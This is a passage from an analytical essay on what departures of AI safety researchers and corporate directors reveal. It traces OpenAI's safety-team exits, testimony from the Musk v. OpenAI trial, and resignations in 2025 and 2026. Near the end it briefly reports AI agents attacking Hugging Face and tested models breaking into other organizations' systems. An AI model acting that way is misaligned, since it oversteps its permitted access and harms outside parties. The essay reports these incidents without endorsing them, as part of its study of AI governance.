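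A low count could simply mean that few directors disagree with their companies. Eckstein and Granov argue against this by citing disputes that emerged later. Peter Thiel, an early Facebook investor, decided in 2022 not to stand again for the board of Meta, Facebook's parent company, and Meta reported no disagreement. According to later press reports, he had objected at a board meeting to its heavy investment in the metaverse, a project to build virtual worlds. Dave Morton left Tesla in 2018 after less than a month as chief accounting officer, without citing any concern about its leadership or financial reporting. It later emerged that he thought senior executives had ignored his concerns about a plan to take the company private. Because Morton wasn't a director, the disagreement clause wouldn't have applied to him. These cases show that the rule can miss disputes, but they don't show how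 often it does.

Eckstein and Granov also explain why directors might keep quiet. A director who protests may get a reputation as a troublemaker and never be invited onto another board. She may also own shares that would lose value, or want to protect friends on the board from an investigation. Companies fear lawsuits and a fall in the share price, and the SEC rarely punishes them for saying too little.

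The law may be another reason. Directors have a *fiduciary duty*, a legal obligation to put the interests of the company and its shareholders first. Two Delaware court decisions in 2013, *Puda Coal* and *Fuqi*, raised the possibility that directors breach this duty by abandoning a company in trouble. Directors also remain responsible for earlier mistakes after they leave. Eckstein and Granov cite a judge who compared departing directors to a pilot who aims a plane full of passengers at a mountain and bails out before it hits.

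Legal risk helps explain why some directors don't resign, but it is a weaker explanation for why others resign quietly, since a director can be liable for abandoning a company whether or not she gives a reason. It may still encourage silence, because a director who says she knew about misconduct gives future plaintiffs evidence that she knew. But Bernard Black and colleagues (2006) showed that outside directors very rarely have to pay anything out of their own pockets, so reputation is probably the stronger reason for silence.

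The rules are stricter for auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's books. When an auditor resigns or the company dismisses it, Item 4.01 of Form 8-K requires the company to disclose any serious disagreement about accounting or the audit over roughly the past two years. This applies even if the two sides settled the disagreement or it wasn't the reason for the change. The company must also ask the departing auditor for a letter to the SEC saying whether it agrees with the company's account. If the same rule covered directors, outsiders would learn much more about whether a departing director had objected to anything.

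### Do the findings carry over to AI safety teams?

The clearest difference between directors and AI safety researchers is legal. A researcher doesn't owe shareholders a director's fiduciary duties, and no equivalent of Item 5.02 requires her employer to report why she left. Even at a listed company, the item's disagreement clause wouldn't cover her. Directors have long owed shareholders candor, and companies have had to disclose disputes with them since 2004, yet almost all directors still leave without a public explanation. Neither requirement applies to researchers, so they will probably explain themselves at least as rarely, unless they care more about the danger than directors usually care about a restatement.

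Directors and AI safety researchers also have different motives for leaving. A director can protect herself by leaving before the bad news, because most of the harm falls on shareholders and on the reputations of those who stayed. Hirschman's argument about public evils implies that a researcher who fears an AI system could kill many people is no safer after resigning. She might still leave to protect her reputation or her conscience, or because she thinks she can do more elsewhere. But she has less reason to leave for self-protection, the motive that best explains why directors' departures predict trouble. She may also hold shares that will be worth much more if the company succeeds, which is a reason to stay.

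AI safety researchers probably know more than outside directors about what goes on in their organizations. Directors meet about a dozen times a year and depend heavily on managers for information, while a researcher may spend every working day testing an AI system. If she leaves because of something she has seen, her concern is likely to be more specific than a director's unease.

Ordinary turnover is also harder to define among AI researchers. Age was the main factor that separated expected departures of directors from surprising ones, but few AI researchers are near retirement. Many leave for a rival company, a start-up or a university, and leaving after three years is not unusual. A model for safety staff would need to include job offers, which outsiders rarely hear about.

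The most serious problem is that the trouble a safety researcher fears is harder to check. Fahlenbrach and colleagues could find out within a year whether a company had restated its accounts or faced a lawsuit. No comparable record exists when a researcher leaves because she thinks the company is training a dangerous system. The harm might take many years to appear, or never appear because someone else prevented it, and neither would show that she was wrong. Researchers could count narrower outcomes, such as security breaches or broken promises to test a model before release, but outsiders often learn of these only if the company or a former employee discloses them.

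There are also too few AI companies for a similar study of safety researchers. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 18.8% to 21.9%, a researcher would need about 2,600 cases with a surprise departure and as many without. At best, one can start from the result for directors, that an unexplained departure is weak evidence of trouble if it was a surprise and almost none if it wasn't, and then argue about whether safety researchers' departures are more or less informative.

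The cause of a departure matters for safety teams too, but so does the loss of expertise. Suppose the only person at a company who knows how to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon leaves to look after a sick parent. Her departure gives outsiders no evidence about whether the company was ignoring a danger, but if nobody can replace her in time, the next model may get a worse test. When a safety team loses many people, outsiders can worry about what the company will fail to check, even if everyone left for innocent reasons.

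## Departures from OpenAI's safety teams, 2020 to 2024

Outsiders can rarely compare a departing employee's farewell statement with what the employee knew when writing it. At OpenAI they partly can, because Elon Musk, a co-founder, later sued the company, and lawyers questioned former insiders under oath. Sutskever's testimony became public in November 2025, and the trial followed in spring 2026.

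OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Most of the departing staff described here worked on the dangers of such future systems. The counts below exclude staff who worked on the safety of existing products.

### A group leaves to found Anthropic

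In late December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. According to the announcement, he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project with less product development and more research. Each side wished the other well, and in 2021 the group founded Anthropic.

Seven former OpenAI leaders were among Anthropic's founders (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Accounts of why they left differ. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) describes two executives who thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was not the reason. He said it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own with people you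 trust.

Sutskever described a power struggle. In a 2023 memo to OpenAI's board, he wrote that Amodei had wanted to run all of the company's research and to have its president, Greg Brockman, fired. Sutskever later testified that these conditions seemed unfair to him, though he admitted he did not know them precisely. The accounts may all be true, since someone who thinks a company is neglecting safety may well want to run its research. But in 2020 the public heard only about a preference for research over products, so the departure was close to a quiet exit.

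Anthropic's founding in 2021 changed the options of those who stayed at OpenAI. Hirschman's argument that those who care most leave first applies only when they have somewhere better to go. A researcher who thought OpenAI careless could now do much the same work at a rival that advertised its caution, and several later moved there.

### The staff threaten to leave, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. Sutskever backed the decision, as did his fellow directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported that by Monday more than 500 of the 700 employees had signed a letter accusing the directors of incompetence and of offering no evidence against Altman. They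 threatened to move to Microsoft "imminently unless all current board members resign", and Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who came.

About 95% of the staff eventually signed, according to Gizmodo. Altman returned on 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher on OpenAI's governance staff, regarded them as the three directors focused on AGI safety.

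The staff got what they wanted without leaving. They had an attractive alternative, the company could not run without them, and they could organize by signing a letter. In Gehlbach's model, members do best under those conditions. But a threat to leave favors whichever side has more people ready to go. The 30 or so employees then working on long-term safety were about 4% of the staff, and a letter from all of them would have put far less pressure on the board.

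The threat also depended on the directors wanting the company to survive. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would go against its mission. By his account, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he thought the answer at that point was "definitely" no. He signed the letter demanding that his own board resign, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

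Sutskever, who signed, testified that he backed Altman's return because he believed the company would otherwise collapse (Hemmadi, 2026). According to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, signed because she feared the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Toner has said that employees backed Altman's return because they stood to make a lot of money from a coming share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and because they were scared to oppose him after seeing him retaliate against critics. Her explanation calls for some caution, since she had just lost to these employees. Still, Campbell's and Sutskever's accounts are enough to show that the 95% figure overstates support for Altman, though nobody knows by how much.

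The safety staff could also conclude that objecting at the highest level had failed. The company's chief scientist had taken his concerns to the board, and the board had acted on them, but its decision was reversed within five days. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Kokotajlo had thought about leaving before the crisis, and that the removal of the three directors "sort of sealed the deal".

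### Two leaders of one team say goodbye

In 2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Both leaders resigned in mid-May 2024.

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). In his post, he called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident that it would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He said he was leaving for a personally meaningful project and would share details later. In June he announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence.

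Leike at first wrote only that he had resigned. Readers noticed that he had not thanked anyone, and a few days later he publicly explained why he had left. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, and the disagreement had reached a breaking point. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also thanked his colleagues warmly and did not mention Altman.

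Most of Leike's statement is general judgement, but others could check his claim that the team was short of computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Lazzaro notes earlier reporting in Fortune that the team never received the promised resources. The reporters relied on people inside the company, since outsiders can't see how it divides up its computing power. Fortune's account supports Leike, though one of its sources may have been on his own team.

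Sutskever ran the same team, so he presumably knew about the shortage too. The difference between the two farewells probably reflects the men's circumstances and temperaments, as Roberts's survey would suggest, more than what each had seen. Sutskever had already fought the leadership and apologized for it. He owned a large stake in OpenAI and was about to start his own company. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks to do nearly the same job. Anthropic gained from his criticism, but he had already given up a senior post over the dispute, so it is hard to dismiss what he wrote as advertising.

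Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman was publicly known, so some commentators read his friendly farewell as a protest. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told Bloomberg that the quarrel arose because people interested in safety, such as Sutskever, wanted significant resources for it and people interested in profit did not (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

### The exit agreements

Farewells written before late May 2024 are hard to interpret because OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticize the company or mention the promise itself. Anyone who refused could lose equity already earned, which was often worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo, who quit in April 2024, refused and gave up a stake worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Vox published the terms in May. Altman acknowledged the problem and at first invited former staff to contact him privately, so anyone who wanted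 to criticize the company had to identify themselves to it first. Later that month, OpenAI released former staff from the promise unless it was mutual. By early June, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, it had also committed to removing some of the more onerous wording from its agreements. Confidentiality agreements, including Kokotajlo's, stayed in force.

Kokotajlo's refusal is better evidence than most resignations. He gave up the money to keep his freedom to speak, and outsiders can weigh that sacrifice without trusting his opinions. It shows that he was sincere, but he could still have been wrong about the danger.

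William Saunders left the superalignment team in February 2024 without giving a reason and declined to comment when asked, so outsiders counting protests that spring would have left him out. He spoke up about six months later, in August, when he and Kokotajlo wrote to a Californian state senator that OpenAI's objections to the senator's AI safety bill "do not seem in good faith".

### The "Right to Warn" letter

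On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind, another AI developer, published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about the risks their employers were creating. Kokotajlo, one of the organizers, told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be the first to build AGI.

The technology newsletter Platformer was sympathetic but disappointed. The Times article included only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo, that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer also complained that the people who sign such letters never connect their general fears to particular products and decisions, and say little about what safe development would look like.

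The signatories had already answered the first criticism in the letter, where they explained that they had signed agreements forbidding them to give details. That is a fair answer where the details concern unreleased models or internal tests. It is a weaker answer to the second criticism, because a researcher can describe how a careful company would decide when to release a model without revealing secrets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the superalignment team, had left OpenAI in April, reportedly because it fired him for leaking. He still published 165 pages on how AI might develop and what could go wrong, on the day the letter was published.

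A letter with few details can still rest on a true complaint. Campbell testified at the trial in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before it was evaluated by OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches*, 2026). This looks like the complaint that Kokotajlo had made in 2024. His account was second-hand and easy for Microsoft to deny, while Campbell's was sworn and named the country and the review that Microsoft had skipped. Outsiders learned those details almost two years after Kokotajlo's complaint, through a lawsuit about something else.

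### "Individually giving up"

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that only about 16 of the about 30 people who had been working on long-term safety at OpenAI were left. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said of the departures.

The figures are one former employee's estimate, and outsiders have no staff list to check them against. Goldman names ten of the leavers, including Sutskever, Leike and another co-founder, John Schulman. Observers who compiled lists in May had named Aschenbrenner, Saunders, Kokotajlo himself and two others. That makes 15 people, one more than the 14 his numbers imply. This small difference shows that the total depends on who counts as safety staff and when the counting starts. OpenAI had also reportedly fired at least one of the 15, which is not evidence that the person had lost confidence in the company.

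Kokotajlo did not claim to know everyone's reasons, but he suspected that most shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and unready for it. He described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about the risks, and thought that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was fit to publish. Schulman gave a different reason when he left for Anthropic that month. He wrote that he wanted to concentrate on alignment, research on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, and that a lack of support for it at OpenAI was not why he was leaving. If he meant it, at least one person on Goldman's list had not given up in Kokotajlo's sense.

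OpenAI neither confirmed nor disputed the numbers. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The company had given the New York Times an almost identical statement about the open letter in June.

Whether 14 departures among 30 safety staff is unusual depends on ordinary turnover among AI researchers, which Kokotajlo did not estimate. The safety staff left separately over several months, which gave OpenAI time to adjust to each loss. In November 2023, by contrast, nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave together, and the board gave way in days. From Kokotajlo's description, the safety staff who left also seem to have stopped expecting to change anything. They may never have learned how many colleagues felt the same, particularly if some had promised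 not to criticize the company.

Prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, said publicly at the time that such fears were overblown and that AGI was decades away. Even if people who disagreed left en masse, an outsider would mainly learn what those people believed.

### What Sutskever had kept back

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, and then OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025. In 2023, Sutskever had compiled a 52-page memo at the request of the independent directors. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. When Molo asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered "Termination". He had also sent the board a critical memo about Brockman, which Molo had not received. The two sides ended the day arguing about whether Molo was entitled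 to it.

In his farewell six months after writing these memos, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI under Altman and Brockman. It is more likely that he left out his doubts than that he had changed his mind. In his testimony at the trial in May 2026, Reuters reported, he described Altman's conduct as "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

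The reason he gave for leaving has held up better. He said under oath that he left because he had "a big new vision" that seemed more suitable for a new company, which matches the personally meaningful project he mentioned in his farewell. This explanation may be incomplete, like the overcommitted director's reason for choosing which board to leave, since he would probably have found it easier to pursue his vision at OpenAI if he had trusted its chief executive. An outsider who read the farewell in May 2024 as a concealed protest would have been right that he distrusted the chief executive, but could have been wrong about why he left.

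Sutskever had also stayed silent before he spoke up. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but it hadn't seemed feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. When he did write to board members, he left Altman out because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear, and he used a message that deleted itself. Although he had influence as the company's chief scientist, he seems to have weighed both of the considerations that Sherf and colleagues emphasize, whether speaking up would have an effect and whether he felt safe doing it.

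Sutskever had good reasons to be courteous when he left. His stake in OpenAI was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion by the time of the trial, and he believed OpenAI was probably paying for his lawyers. These interests would encourage him to go easy on the company, so his criticism under oath is more credible than it would be from someone who stood to gain from it.

### How good is the evidence?

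The disclosures are less independent than the number of witnesses suggests. Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from Murati. He also relied on her for the claim that Altman had been pushed out of an earlier job for similar behavior, and never asked the colleague who had told her. He had named several people the directors might want to talk to, but didn't know whether anyone had done so. The memo also dealt with whether Altman had misled Murati about sending GPT-4 Turbo to the Deployment Safety Board. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether the model had gone through that review, Sutskever did not know. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

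The directors relied partly on Sutskever, and Sutskever on Murati, so an outsider who counts them as separate witnesses may count some of Murati's evidence more than once. Murati has now testified herself, which helps. TechYes' *Musk v altman proved that ai is led by the wrong people* reports her testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's legal team had approved skipping a safety review for a model, and that this turned out to be false. In video testimony reported in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, she also said he had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

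Before the trial, Murati had been more guarded. According to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner complained in 2024 that some executives had since tried to minimize what they told the board, apparently meaning Murati. If so, Murati, a senior insider, publicly understated her concerns for more than two years.

Altman rejected the testimony and told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Two of the directors who replaced the old board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had written in 2024 that after six months of near-daily contact they found him "highly forthcoming". OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. The court therefore did not decide who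 was telling the truth about 2023.

### Danger, distrust or priorities?

In November 2023, Musk wanted to know what Sutskever had seen that scared him enough to fire Altman (Fortune, 2023). Many people online guessed that it was a technical breakthrough, but nothing in the testimony described here supports that guess.

| What came out | Who described it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Altman lied to executives and set them against one another. | Sutskever, in his 2023 memo and under oath | Distrust |
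| The board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. | Toner, in a 2024 interview | Distrust |
| Altman wrongly claimed legal approval for skipping a safety review. | Murati, under oath | Distrust, over a safety procedure |
| Microsoft released GPT-4 in India before the safety board had evaluated it. | Campbell, under oath, and apparently Kokotajlo in 2024 | Safety procedure |
| The superalignment team struggled to get computing power. | Leike, on leaving, and press reports | Priorities |
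| OpenAI moved from research toward products. | Campbell, under oath, and Kokotajlo in 2024 | Priorities |

The directors and Sutskever mostly cited distrust of Altman, while the researchers mostly cited the company's priorities. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal, and described a pattern involving his candor and his resistance to oversight. A law firm hired by the new board had reached a similar view in March 2024, blaming a breakdown of trust and ruling out concerns about product safety. Sun (2025), in *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*, likewise concludes that the crisis was a failure of governance and had little to do with ideology.

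McCauley testified, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), that the board doubted whether it could trust what Altman told it just as the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. Distrust of this kind is a safety concern even if no existing model is dangerous. The directors could not test models themselves, so if the chief executive misreported whether a model had passed a review, they had no other dependable way to find out. The same would be true of most researchers who were not on the reviewing team.

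The lawsuit also influenced what came out. Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission, so the lawyers asked about honesty, money and control, and had little reason to ask what a particular model could do. A researcher with a technical worry about an unreleased system could have testified without anyone raising it. The disclosures do make a hidden breakthrough in November 2023 less likely, because Sutskever would have been expected to mention one in his memo, and the parts that lawyers read out deal with management. They are much weaker evidence about what the 14 who left in 2024 knew, since few of them have testified.

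### Speaking up after the departures

OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team in May 2024, days after its leaders resigned. Kokotajlo said some members moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects, and that he still had friends at the company working on AGI safety. OpenAI created a safety and security committee to advise on critical decisions, opened an anonymous hotline for staff concerns, and in August appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI security, to its board.

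The moves may have preserved much of the research, but a dispersed group finds it harder to object. A team with two well-known leaders can complain together about its share of computing power, and Leike could make the dispute public by resigning. Once its members work under several managers, each has to argue alone, and a manager can refuse one researcher more easily than a whole team. A hotline helps somebody who has seen a particular breach of the rules, but it does little for somebody who thinks the company's priorities are wrong, because the people who answer it already know those priorities.

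Kokotajlo thought that opinion inside OpenAI had shifted as well. He told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what the majority thinks and on the incentives people face. If so, each departure makes the next objector look more eccentric. He no longer worked there, and the remaining staff might describe the change differently, but his account is consistent with how Thomson's doubters lost influence without anyone forbidding them to speak.

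At the end of 2024, Campbell learned that OpenAI was also dissolving her team, AGI Readiness, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Members could look for other jobs at the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She testified that OpenAI's mission would be difficult to achieve "without that kind of work being done". Under cross-examination she accepted that commercial AI products need enormous computing power, but she did not think the mission necessarily needed it. She also said OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's own company, xAI, which makes her a more believable witness for his side.

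Campbell's departure doesn't fit neatly into either exit or ordinary turnover. The job she had chosen disappeared, and the others on offer did not interest her. OpenAI did not fire or silence her, and she did not leave in anger. A personnel department could record that she declined reassignment, while a critic could say that OpenAI forced out a safety researcher.

OpenAI completed its conversion to a for-profit structure in October 2025. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, were preparing to go public. Staff with unsold equity have more to lose if they damage the company, even without a non-disparagement agreement. A listed company would also fall under the disclosure rule for directors, which does not cover researchers such as Leike. If OpenAI had been listed in November 2023, it might have had to describe its dispute with Toner and McCauley to investors.

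## AI departures in 2025 and 2026, explained and unexplained

After OpenAI released most former staff from their non-disparagement promises in 2024, people who left could usually criticize the company without risking shares they had already earned, though confidentiality agreements still applied. The table lists the best-documented departures from large AI developers since then and sorts each explanation by whether it gave readers a hint, a general judgement, or a new, checkable fact.

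| Person | Employer and job | On a safety team? | Left | First public reason | What the text gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Adler | OpenAI, safety lead | Yes | Late 2024 | 27 January 2025 | General judgement |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, head of safeguards research | Yes | 9 February 2026 | Same day | Hint |
| Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba | xAI, co-founders | No | 9 and 10 February 2026 | None | Nothing |
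| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, research scientist | Apparently not | February 2026 | 11 February 2026 | General judgement about a public plan |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind, alignment researcher | Yes | July 2026 | July 2026 | A claim about a contract, checkable by anyone who can read it |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic, head of a research infrastructure team | No | About late August 2026 | 26 November 2026 | General judgement, supported by public facts |
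| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, pretraining researcher | No | 8 September 2026 | Same day | General judgement |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, safety transparency lead | Yes | By early October 2026 | 3 October 2026 | General judgement, with incidents that were probably already public |

None of them clearly revealed a new fact that outsiders could verify independently. Three of the seven who explained themselves did not work on safety, including Coxon, who drew by far the most attention. The list omits departures that no journalist noticed, and nobody knows how many there were.

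### Adler's fear of the race

Adler worked on the safety of OpenAI's product launches and of more speculative future systems. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, reported that Adler had been there for four years and announced his departure some weeks after leaving. Adler called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" and wrote that no company had a solution to alignment. He was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development and wondered whether humanity would last long enough for him to need retirement savings.

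Adler criticized the race among AI companies, arguing that even a company that wanted to be careful would face rivals who cut corners to catch up. In the passages Nolan quoted, he made no specific accusation against OpenAI, and he said he would miss many parts of working there. A reader can't tell whether his fear was the reason he left.

Readers didn't have to trust him to assess his remark about alignment, though, because other specialists could contradict it. Twenty months later Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked on the problem at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Marks wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

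### February 2026

Four people announced that they were leaving three AI companies between 9 and 11 February 2026, and journalists quickly wrote about them as a group. Only Sharma clearly fits the description in Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, which concluded that "key people tasked with keeping AI safe" were leaving over ethical concerns.

He had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since it formed in early 2025, and had worked on AI flattery and defenses against bioterrorism. He posted the letter he had sent to colleagues, in which he warned that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises. He also wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He said he had seen this in himself, in the organization, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and in society at large.

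The letter's sentence about the organization is only a hint of criticism, since it could be read as applying equally to the author and everybody else. Readers filled in the details themselves. Business Today's *Anthropic's head of AI safety Mrinank Sharma resigns* noted that Anthropic had released a new model days earlier and repeated a suggestion that pressure to ship quickly might have weakened its safety work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* raised the possibility that his shares may have just vested. The passages these articles quoted support neither guess. Anthropic had not commented when Business Today published its article.

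Hitzig was much more specific. In a New York Times essay she objected to OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, whose users, she wrote, had created an unprecedented "archive of human candor". OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers. Hitzig predicted that it would eventually break these rules, because it was building a business with strong incentives to do so. The plan and the promises were public, so readers could assess her argument without inside knowledge, and in a few years they can check whether she was right.

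Wu and Ba gave no reason for leaving xAI. Their farewells were friendly, and after they left, half of the company's founders were gone. According to Tech Brew, Musk, who runs xAI, then made it sound as though he had pushed them out, so outsiders can't be sure the two men chose to leave. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) nevertheless counted them among researchers who "aren't leaving quietly" and were raising red flags about safety. Harsh Mehta, Behnam Neyshabur and the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro had recently left Anthropic. PC Gamer reported only that they seemed to be staying in or around the AI industry.

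Some people who seem to leave quietly have already protested to their colleagues. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* describes Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI. Before leaving, he sent colleagues a message accusing the company of turning his team into a propaganda arm and discouraging research on AI's negative effects. The public learned of his protest because the message got out.

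Ryan Beiermeister's case is harder to classify. OpenAI fired her from her job as a safety executive in early January 2026, alleging sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. The sequence raises the possibility of retaliation, but it would look the same if OpenAI had a genuine complaint against her.

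### Turner's contract dispute

Alex Turner spent more than two years working on alignment at Google DeepMind. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), he resigned in July because Google had signed a Pentagon deal that, he wrote, lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He had reportedly first won more than 250 employees' support for a petition and sent leadership a 25-page alternative proposal.

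Google replied that it still opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner answered that those commitments aren't binding. Both can be true, because a company can sincerely oppose something that its contract allows. Anyone with the contract could check what it forbids, as Judge Ho could compare Sassoon's claims with the documents in the Adams case, but outsiders can't do so unless Google or the Pentagon shows it to them.

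### What Coxon claimed

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, researching pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. His job was to make models more capable. The headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) referred to what he had seen "in 3 years of working at the lab", but he had been at Anthropic for only four months.

Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprinted most of his posts. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because no one else would act responsibly. He thought agreements between American companies to slow down had become more feasible, and that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He ended by asking other researchers whether they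 wanted to keep their heads down or call for different conditions.

Coxon later told the news site Axios two things that affect how much weight to give what he wrote. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Anthropic's shares vest only after six months, so he left with none. He gave up a valuable stake that was two months from vesting, which is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he worried about what people would do as the pressure grew. His statement "Neither company is acting responsibly" was therefore a judgment about the strategy of racing, and someone who thinks Anthropic is right to race could accept every fact he reported and still disagree with him.

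### What happened after his post

Mint reported that the post had more than 125 million views, while Fortune reported that 100 million people had seen it. The view count is the safer figure, because one person can view a post several times. The response among AI staff is better evidence that the post had an effect. Hubinger wrote on the same day that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance of this within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and he considered the risk from current models low. Marks added that more senior employees were more worried.

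Staff at other companies joined in. *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times report in The Straits Times, names Julie Steele at OpenAI, who wanted companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind, who was "worried that AI will kill us all". Six of the dozen employees its reporters spoke to said that AI workers were now urging top executives to pause development.

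The reporters also saw messages from inside Anthropic. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote. "It's just public-facing now." Another was pleased that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". Unlike the East Germans in Gehlbach's account of 1989, Anthropic staff already knew what their colleagues thought. Coxon seems mainly to have made it easier to say what they thought in public, where people had been afraid of looking extreme.

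Coxon wasn't the only cause. The attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face had become public in July, and nine of the reporters' sources said that employees had gathered then to discuss what to do. Nolan reported that more than 1,300 employees of AI developers had signed a letter that month calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) notes that hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, had written that he was wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast. Many people were ready to agree with Coxon when he resigned, and the same post a year earlier might have had no more effect than Adler's.

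Politicians responded within days. Representative Ro Khanna called the outpouring "a wake-up call" and wanted a new regulatory agency, and members of both parties, including Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, called for investigations. On 12 September Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed. Four days is a short time to write such an essay and change a company's position, so he may well have been working on it already. Anthropic had also taken part in the industry's earlier pauses, after the models it was testing broke into other organizations' systems.

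Anthropic responded that it regularly tested its models for dangerous capabilities, published its research, and favored "a lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace releases together. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, wrote that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not properly safeguard. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further and called for safety rules enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. Google DeepMind declined to comment. In the replies that the New York Times reported, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI denied Coxon's account of what their staff feared.

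### Can anyone test such warnings?

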